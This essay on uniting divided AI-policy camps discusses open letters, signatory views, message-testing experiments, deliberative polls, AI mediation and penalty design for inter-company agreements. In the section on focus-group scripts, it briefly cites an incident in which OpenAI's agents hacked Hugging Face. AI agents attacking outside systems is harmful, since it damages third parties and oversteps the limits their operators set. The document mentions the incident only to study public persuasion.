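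The commission agreed on particular results without a shared theory. People can also agree on a principle without agreeing what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. An agreement on principle leaves the hard decisions to somebody else. Sunstein notes that American legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing on general requirements, such as rules that are "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". People outside the bargain then had to work out what those words meant.

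### From law to AI policy

Researchers had already proposed several ways to bring together people who study AI's present harms and people who study its long-term dangers. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they unite around their shared interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of problems as disconnected.

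In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels caused some of the trouble. They replaced the single divide with four dimensions: how capable the AI is, which impacts matter, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Many people then fall between the camps. For example, someone might study today's surveillance software because it could one day help make a dictatorship permanent.

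These proposals work best if the camps have more in common than they think. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suspected that the camps do, but wanted a method that would work even if they don't, and borrowed one from Sunstein. They recommend it when nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem cannot wait. They acknowledge that both conditions are matters of judgement, and someone who thinks AI policy is not urgent has no reason to stop arguing before the dispute is settled.

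Their historical evidence that unity helps is thin. They suggest that a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 may have weakened that field's influence on policy. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. But those scientists also had links to American officials and Soviet colleagues, so their influence may not have come from their unity.

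### When the reasons start to matter

An agreement of this kind can break down when the camps' different reasons for supporting it lead them to different conclusions about a particular case. Stix and Maas suggest, for example, that both camps could support more caution about publishing AI research, some because criminals and propagandists might misuse it, and others because developing advanced AI in the open might be dangerous in the long run. Suppose a company wants to publish a method that is useless to criminals but greatly speeds up AI research. Only those worried about advanced AI would object, and the agreement would not settle the dispute.

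Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle, and they raise two further problems. Camps that settle on a policy early may cut short a discussion that would have led them to a better one. If the text is loosely worded, the camps may agree only on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They call this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop arguing about their principles and still do nothing. Their remedy is to tie the agreement to a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

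This is a good answer to vagueness but only a partial answer to brittleness, because the tests will need revising as AI changes and the camps may want different revisions. Judges also have to decide the case in front of them, and their decision takes effect whatever their reasons, whereas people who sign an open letter decide nothing. Even a phrase as vague as "a margin of safety" can lead to real rules if an agency has the power and the duty to interpret it, but the same phrase in an open letter may produce none.

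### Four public statements

Since 2023, four widely signed statements have tried to unite people who disagree about AI.

| | Demand | Who should act | Signatures | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI labs, immediately, or else governments | More than 30,000 | Limits on existing products and most research |
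| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody named | Hundreds at first | Any particular measure |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Nobody named | More than 130,000 | Who would enforce the ban and who could lift it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development | The US government, with no deadline | 1,386, all from AI companies | When to use the tools |

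The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was the most specific of the four. It set a length, a threshold and a starting date for the pause, and asked that outsiders be able to verify it. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, tried to limit how many people the demand would put off. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the demand did not affect systems already on the market. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, according to Fortune (2023).

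The letter also tried to appeal to the present-harms camp. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and its first reference was a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. But Bender and Gebru publicly rejected the letter within days. Drafters who want a camp's support evidently need to ask its members what they would sign, not just cite their research.

No leading developer paused. The letter quoted OpenAI's view that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and added, "That point is now." More than three years later, OpenAI responded to "Pacing the Frontier" by saying that AI progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

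Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which, unlike the letter, made no specific demand. Its single sentence ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who had not signed the pause letter signed this one, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, as well as Chinese academics and a member of Congress. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a suspicion that is hard to dispel when executives sign something that commits them to nothing.

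The center said it aimed to create common knowledge: people who took the risk seriously would know that others did too, and would know that the others knew it. This could help in a stag hunt, where a developer holds back only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too. But a signature that requires no sacrifice should not raise that confidence much.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is nearly a textbook case of Sunstein's idea. Its introduction lists worries that include economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and human extinction, and the statement calls for the same ban in response to all of them. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter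 on AI safety in its newsletter. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one.

The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence was safe and "strong public buy-in". Someone who wants superintelligence in ten years can accept those conditions, and so can someone who expects them never to be met. Left and right have since promoted different measures. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked for compulsory government review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Bernie Sanders proposed a legal ban on superintelligence that autumn and announced it with another progressive. Bannon's group may still favour a ban, but so far no bill has drawn support as broad as the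 statement's.

### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) requests "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Mowshowitz, it won signatures partly because it asks for preparation instead of immediate action, uses the word "pace" instead of "pause", and does not spell out the danger to human survival. Nate Soares would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares' wording but thought "stop" would have lost many signatories.

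Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks." He thought the public would take it to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous.

The employees' comments show how much the wording allowed. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied all 70 that were public on the first day. Some of them are hard to reconcile:

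| Signatory | View |
|---|---|
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Governments should impose binding rules now |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Progress is not yet dangerously fast, but the option to slow down is worth having |
| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Slowing down should mean moving effort into safety, not doing less research |
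| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt is better than a panicked one |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a slowdown put AI in too few hands |
| Lauren Deason, Meta | Somebody still needs to define what pacing means |

Carroll wants the tools because he thinks the world may soon have to use them. Sawyer wants them partly as protection against a badly designed slowdown. If the US government announced a slowdown tomorrow, Carroll would probably support it and Sawyer might not, and neither would be contradicting what he signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreeing. But only about 6 per cent of the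 first day's 1,134 signatories left a public comment, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

Outsiders also read their own preferences into the petition. A week after its release, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026) while arguing for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the petition does not mention. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes him as trying to take both sides of the debate, since OpenAI also backed investment in openly available AI.

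The statement led to more discussion. In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him. But White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still struggling to reach a consensus.

### Breadth or force

Each contested clause in a demand reduces the number of people who will sign it. Suppose a draft has five such clauses and 80 per cent of possible signatories accept each one. If their objections are unrelated, about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) will accept all five. The loss is smaller when the same people object to several clauses, as accelerationists probably would.

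Losing signatories matters less when the remaining ones can act. The 1,386 employees cannot commit their companies, and those who commented did so in a personal capacity. A promise from five chief executives to hold back a type of model could achieve more than a demand for the same thing from 100,000 members of the public. A demand for a law needs broader support, because politicians want to know that many voters will back them. The drafter therefore has to decide whether the text is a promise by its signatories or a way to put pressure on others before deciding how much breadth of support to give up.

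A broad text can also be a first step towards a specific one, as when Congress agrees on a vague standard and an agency fills in the details. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly for this reason. He valued it for making the possible need for coordination widely known, and wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved, though the text does not oblige them to.

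### How a weak agreement gives itself away

Signatories may later oppose a measure that seems to follow from what they signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023. The next year, OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm. This didn't contradict the statement, which hadn't mentioned any measure. A drafter can look for this problem in advance by asking each prospective signatory which of several real bills they would support.

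Musk is a less clear case. He may have wanted a limit on everyone while being unwilling to hold back alone. He signed the pause letter, then founded xAI the same year and later trained models more powerful than GPT-4, which looks like hypocrisy, but he also supported SB 1047. Wanting a shared limit would be consistent with the pause letter, which called for all the key developers to pause and for governments to step in if the companies did not act quickly.

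The list of signatories can also reveal that a camp is missing. On the first day, "Pacing the Frontier" had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously absent, although any tool for pacing the whole frontier would have to cover it. He quotes an estimate that 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening, so the statement should not be taken as the view of the whole workforce. It is good evidence that people at rival companies can agree on a text. But because only employees of AI companies could sign, it does not show that the catastrophe-focused and present-harms camps can do the same.

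Demands often make nobody in particular responsible for acting. "Pacing the Frontier" does better than the extinction and superintelligence statements because it names the US government, but the government has hundreds of agencies and the text gives none of them a deadline. A demand is specific enough if a journalist could call a particular official on a particular day and ask whether the job was done.

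### Making a vague demand specific

A binding version of "Pacing the Frontier" might read as follows, with invented figures:

> By 30 June 2027, the US Secretary of Commerce should publish a tested method for measuring how much computing power each frontier developer uses for automated AI research, and offer it to other governments, including China's. After that date, if any American developer doubles its use within six months, every American developer must stop increasing its own for three months.

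The signatories' comments suggest whom this would lose.

| Clause | Who might refuse to sign | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A named official and a date | Probably few people | No public comment from the first day objects to either |
| A fixed trigger | Dawn Song of Meta | She warned against arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture the real risk |
| A compulsory freeze | Joshua Achiam and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI | Achiam hopes the tools will not be excessive, and Krisciunas is wary of governments and regulatory capture |
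| American companies only | Moore, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic | Moore does not want to slow down while competitors advance, and Reynolds-Haertle thinks that everyone has to take part |

Surraco and Carroll might well sign, though Soares would presumably think three months far too short. Members of the present-harms camp would have little reason to sign, because the text does nothing about bias, working conditions or training data. Adding compulsory disclosure of training data might attract some of them but lose signatories who think their employers' data should stay secret. Making the freeze conditional on China accepting the same limit could bring back Moore and Reynolds-Haertle, but it would also let China block the freeze.

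Almost all of these losses come from the second sentence. Keeping only the first would make the demand much weaker, since no company would have to slow down, but the drafter could probably keep most of the original signatories. In July 2027, anyone could check whether the Secretary had published the method.

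## Testing messages and deliberation across camps

Comments on a petition give only a rough idea of who would sign a stricter one. A drafter can learn more by showing the stricter text to randomly chosen people, showing others a rival text or nothing, and comparing their answers. Organisers can test a meeting's effect the same way if they also question similar people who did not attend.

Such a test has to measure more than the average level of support. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 70 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other support a limit on training larger models. Suppose also that three messages each raise overall support from 60 to 63 per cent.

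| | More supportive party | Less supportive party | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Message about company power | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| Message about children | 73 | 53 | 20 |
| Message about national security | 70 | 56 | 14 |

The three messages do equally well on average, but the one about company power wins over nobody in the less supportive party and widens the gap between the parties. A campaign for a bill that needs votes from both parties would do better with either of the other two.

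### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. To achieve this, the real effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. If support is near 60 per cent and each arm of the experiment (each group that gets the same treatment) has n people, the standard error of the difference between two arms is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/n). For a three-point effect,

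n = 2.8² × 0.48/0.03² ≈ 4,200.

The experiment therefore needs about 8,400 people in all. Detecting a three-point difference between the parties in the message's effect takes four times as many, or about 16,800 in each arm. Each party supplies only half the people, so the standard error of the effect within one party is √2 times as large. Subtracting one party's effect from the other's multiplies the error by √2 again, which doubles it overall, and halving it takes four times as many people. With 4,200 in each arm, a researcher could reliably detect only a difference of six points or more, such as the one for the company-power message in the table.

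Questioning the same people before and after the message reduces the sample sizes needed. If the correlation between their two answers is 0.8, about 1,500 people in each arm are enough for the overall effect and about 6,000 for the comparison between parties. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

Both arms also have to answer the same question. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the pollsters framed it, a far bigger difference than most messages make. Including a message that ought to have an effect is also useful. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on describing AI in human terms, gave one group articles about severe risks from AI to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Without such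 a check, a researcher who finds no effect can't tell whether the message was weak or the test was unable to detect a change.

### Messages about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report one of the largest message tests on AI policy, a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. A control group of 3,304 read no message. The others each read one of three statements by a fictional politician, about 2,700 people per statement. The politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation in the optimistic statement, and predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers in the pessimistic one. The balanced statement combined the two.

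In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or took away.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the statements worked on people of different political ideologies. But if the sample split into two equal political halves, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about seven points or more between them, which is larger than any effect in the table. So the statements could have worked noticeably better on one side undetected.

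There is better evidence that the statements brought optimists and pessimists about AI closer together. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were initially optimistic, and the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the balanced statement were also about six points more likely to choose the balanced petition.

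This moderation would be awkward for a campaign, because people who read the balanced statement were also less willing to sign a petition. Stated willingness was a poor guide to action, though, since almost 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition and only about 3 per cent did.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, about a quarter of the original sample, and found no remaining differences between the groups. A sample that small had a good chance of detecting the pessimistic statement's effect if all of it had lasted, but would probably have missed it if only half had. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys and may have obscured any remaining effect.

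Messages in favour of AI can also change views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Presenting those effects as positive lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The entire sample was about half the size of one arm in the worked example, too small to show a modest difference between the parties.

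### Children, catastrophe and other themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, covering six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about children did consistently well, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this theme appeals to both parties.

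The exercise ranked the messages, so it can't show whether even the top ones changed anyone's mind. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, and they recommend using everyday worries to build support for rules against larger risks. But someone who signs a petition about children's chatbots has not agreed to a limit on training frontier models, so a test of the strategy would have to measure support for that limit.

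The weakness of messages about extinction may also depend on what people know. In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants no longer dismissed warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

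This is a promising lead for anyone trying to persuade people who distrust the companies' leaders, but focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the dangers sounded like science fiction. A proper test would show thousands of people the same script, but include the Hugging Face incident for only a randomly chosen half.

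Engagious also found that participants supported six specific measures, including incident reports and a way to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". The most successful script moved from present problems to the Hugging Face incident and then to future dangers. Combining these themes should do little harm, since Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about catastrophe did not make people worry less about present harms.

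National security may appeal more to Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported testing the most capable models for threats to national security. Government-led safety standards had the support of 61 per cent of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats. But these were different proposals, so the poll does not show that security arguments would win Republican support for the same law. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

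Messages about company power have been tested differently. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One of them told viewers that its opponents "work for the bots". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, objected that the research was a party messaging document presented as an objective account of public opinion. The measure of success is a more serious problem for a campaign that wants both parties' votes, because a video that wins votes for Democrats by attacking Republicans scores well even if it makes Republican politicians less willing to support an AI law. A less partisan version might appeal to both sides, since 50 per cent of Trump voters in the Blue Rose research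 put help for workers displaced by AI ahead of incentives for technology companies, while 24 per cent chose the incentives.

### Making a risk feel close

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people can't relate the danger to their own lives. An experiment on other issues suggests that making a danger personal may not be enough. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people write a story with an AI's help about how a policy problem would affect them personally. In one study of 1,007 people, the scenario was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to science funding. In another, of 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Other participants read a story written by experts.

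Compared with the experts' stories, the personal stories made both problems feel closer by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but they raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations and for science funding by only 0.16. The studies used different questions and different kinds of expert story, so the subject may not explain all of the difference. Even so, a campaign has good reason to measure support for a particular policy as well as worry.

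Personal stories also take more work to produce than a standard message, and the extra effort may not be worthwhile. Argyle (2025) studied political persuasion by AI on other issues and found little evidence that tailoring messages to each reader, or letting readers discuss them with the AI, worked much better than a single generic message.

### Conversations that defy party expectations

A message can win support for a measure without making the parties less hostile to each other. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether a surprising conversation could reduce that hostility. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their opinion and discussed it with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The issues were general ones, most often the economy, so the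 study was not about AI policy.

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for either the participant's own party or the other one, and to either agree or disagree with the participant. They measured hostility by how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap averaged 47.5 points at the start.

Kim and colleagues compared each surprising conversation with one in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with the participant. A chatbot from the other party that agreed reduced the gap in warmth by 5.3 points and the perceived distance between the parties' opinions on the issue by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced these by 3.1 and 4.6 points, respectively. Participants' own opinions on the issue did not measurably change.

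People surprised by an opponent who agreed with them felt warmer towards the other party, while those surprised by an ally who disagreed mainly felt cooler towards their own. Both changes count as less polarisation, but only feeling warmer towards opponents has much chance of helping the parties cooperate.

About 500 people in each arm were enough to detect these overall effects, because participants answered on a 100-point scale both before and after the conversation. The experiment was less able to detect differences between the parties. Talking with the agreeable opponent had a significant effect in both parties. Talking with the dissenting ally had a significant effect only among Democrats, but the experiment could reliably detect a party difference only if it was at least nearly five points, which is more than the whole effect of that conversation.

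At least four weeks later, 82 per cent of the participants answered the questions again. Almost every effect had disappeared, except that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view. Because so many people returned, this is much stronger evidence of fading than Battiston and colleagues' follow-up. Kim and colleagues think repeated conversations may be necessary, but participants liked the surprising conversations less and were less willing to have more of them.

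Positions on AI policy might also be less surprising. A Republican who supports abortion rights defies expectations, but many voters see little difference between the parties on AI, so a Republican who supports AI regulation may not seem unusual. The technique could become more useful if party leaders continue to move apart on AI.

### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll gives people longer to think than a message or a four-turn conversation does. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed the method in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers question a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then talk in small groups, put questions to experts who disagree, and answer the original questions again. Average opinion often changes substantially. The method can also bring the parties'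 views closer, particularly on complicated policies rather than symbolic issues tied to people's identities. Most rules for frontier developers are complicated rather than symbolic, at least for now.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* applied the method to AI policy. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, and the organisers compared them with control groups. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI, so the exercise was closer to the concerns of the present-harms camp than to the question of how fast to develop frontier models.

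The national group was also small for a study of bridging. If a fifth of its 202 members switched sides on a yes-or-no question, the smallest net shift the study could reliably detect would be about nine points. For a difference in net shift between two equal-sized parties, the minimum would be about 18 points, and chance variation in the control group would raise both figures. Much larger deliberations are possible, such as one described on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page that brought together more than 6,300 people from 32 countries online, though they discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, not AI policy.

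When participants are not selected at random, they may be very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Before the event, 93 per cent already thought reducing this risk should be a global priority. Among people new to the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them. The study had no control group and its audience had chosen to come, so these figures are weak evidence of how the same event would affect sceptics.

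Another objection is that participants in a deliberative poll choose among options that the organisers have set, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. A poll on audits and incident reports can't reveal that people would have preferred a pause. Members of a citizens' panel, who are also usually chosen by lot, can write their own recommendations, which avoids this problem. But it is harder to measure how far their views have moved on a proposal that did not exist when they arrived.

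### Measuring whether a group has come together

One way to measure convergence is to divide the standard deviation of people's answers after a discussion by the standard deviation before it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports ratios of 0.75 for one statement and 0.95 for another, so the spread of opinion fell by 25% on the first and only 5% on the second. A single ratio for the whole event would not have shown this difference.

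*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instead measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group. Discussion narrowed this distance in every version of the experiment, and narrowed it most among people who had first reflected on their views with an AI's guidance. Individuals changed their opinions by similar amounts whether or not they had prepared this way, so the guided groups must have converged more because of the direction in which people moved.

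Opinion can also change in important ways without its spread changing. Suppose 50 people support a pause and 50 oppose it, then half of each side switch. The group is still split 50–50, with the same standard deviation, but each original camp is now evenly divided. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) warns that deliberation can rearrange opinion in ways that standard measures of polarisation overlook. Such mixing could matter more to someone building a coalition than a narrower spread, because people who no longer agree with their old camp may be freer to bargain.

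### The Habermas Machine

Small groups usually need a skilled moderator, and AI could take over part of that job. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Participants first write down their opinions. One language model then drafts several group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants criticise the leading draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

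*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators more than 56 per cent of the time. It adds that the machine took account of dissenting opinions and did not simply side with the majority. Tessler and colleagues also found that participants' views tended to converge, and they obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population. The participants discussed British political questions, so the study is evidence about mediation in general but did not test whether the machine could reconcile the AI camps.

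The 56 per cent preference is also modest, since people favoured the human mediator's statement in more than four comparisons out of ten. A system that searches for broad endorsement may produce statements as vague as the weakest open letters. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

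*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes, as a partial answer, that a mediator can also produce a statement of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A group discussing frontier AI might agree that companies should report serious incidents but disagree about whether to publish the reports. Negotiators could then settle whether to publish separately, for example by a vote. Pol.is, an online system that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements, is useful for the same purpose because it maps the disagreement without trying to write a consensus.

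AI mediators can process thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Human attention therefore limits how widely the method can be used.

### Trusting an AI to mediate about AI

People could be least willing to accept an AI mediator when the subject is AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a representative survey experiment, found that people who learned that a deliberation used AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Their reactions depended on their attitudes towards AI.

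This could bias the results before anybody speaks. Suppose half of those invited distrust AI, and 10 per cent of them accept, compared with 20 per cent of the others. People who distrust AI would then make up only a third of the group. Organisers could give their answers extra weight afterwards, but that would not add the missing arguments to the discussion. Members of the present-harms camp might also object to a mediator built by a frontier developer, however well it performed.

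Distrust may matter less once people have agreed to take part. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that writing with an AI made distant risks feel closer, even to people who viewed AI unfavourably. However, that was a writing exercise, and the AI had no influence over a group's conclusions. Researchers could test this directly by inviting people from all the camps to discuss the same AI bill, randomly assigning groups to a human or an AI mediator, and comparing who came, who stayed and who accepted the final statement.

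### Getting anyone to act on the results

Even a deliberation that everybody trusts may change nothing, because legislators answer to the whole electorate, and most voters have not spent a weekend with briefing papers and experts. Fishkin has looked for a way around this problem. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether technology could spread organised deliberation to ordinary voters. It draws on an unusually large experiment whose participants the researchers contacted again a year later, at the American midterm elections. A similar follow-up would be valuable for AI policy, since politicians have more reason to respond to a deliberation that changes votes.

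Companies can act on the results without waiting for an election. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also runs an Industry-Wide Forum, in which AI companies are partners and members of the public discuss AI agents. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said the forum would help companies develop "products that are responsive to public opinion", and the organisers expected more companies to join in 2026. His statement does not commit Meta to adopting any of the public's recommendations. Before the next forum, each company could promise to reply publicly to every recommendation within 90 days, saying whether it would adopt it and why. Outsiders could then count how often each company refused.

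## Designing an agreement among competing companies

A company can promise to answer every public recommendation and still reject them all. An agreement with its competitors could bind it more tightly, but the drafters would have to settle what the agreement limits, who must join before it takes effect, how to check compliance, what the penalty is for breaking it, and who imposes that penalty. AI companies and the White House proposed several plans in the autumn of 2026, and most leave some of these points open.

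### What to limit and who has to join

An agreement can limit the computing power used to build a model, the capability of the finished model, or what a company does with it. Computing power is the easiest to measure because it comes from chips, which can be counted. But developers keep getting more out of the same chips. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks such efficiency gains explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research, so progress could continue under a limit on computing power alone. Capability is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to measure.

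A limit on capability can be a speed limit, which caps how much models improve each year, or a ceiling, which caps how capable they can become. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* raised the idea of an agreed speed limit. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some agreed scale and a rival's score 80. If nobody may improve by more than 10 per cent a year, they score at most 110 and 88 a year later, and the rival can't catch up as long as the leader keeps improving at the maximum rate. Under a ceiling of 110, the leader has to stop at 110 and the rival can draw level. A leading company that wanted to protect its position would therefore prefer the speed limit.

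An agreement that takes effect only when every company has signed protects each of them from slowing down alone, but it gives each one a veto. If six companies each have a 90 per cent chance of signing and decide independently, the chance that all six sign is 53 per cent. If only five have to sign, the chance that the agreement takes effect rises to 89 per cent, but one company may stay outside. That company would do little damage if it were far behind the others, but if it were near the front it could take their customers and cause the same accidents they were trying to prevent. Drafters could therefore name the companies that have to sign and let the others join later.

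### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company would gain 3 by secretly breaking the agreement, and inspectors would catch it half the time. On average the company would lose half of the penalty, so the penalty has to be at least 6 to cancel the gain. In general,

penalty ≥ gain ÷ chance of detection.

The penalty would have to be at least 30 if inspectors caught one cheat in ten, but only about 3.3 if they caught nine in ten. Better inspection can therefore replace harsher punishment, which is useful because few companies would sign an agreement that could ruin them.

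The company in this example keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If the enforcer could also take the gain away, for instance by blocking the model, a fine of 3 would be enough, since the company would have an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 3.

Mistaken accusations raise the necessary penalty further. Suppose inspectors also accuse an honest company one time in ten. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5. An honest company would lose 0.75 on average by taking part. Vague limits make such mistakes more likely, so a company that intends to comply should want precise limits.

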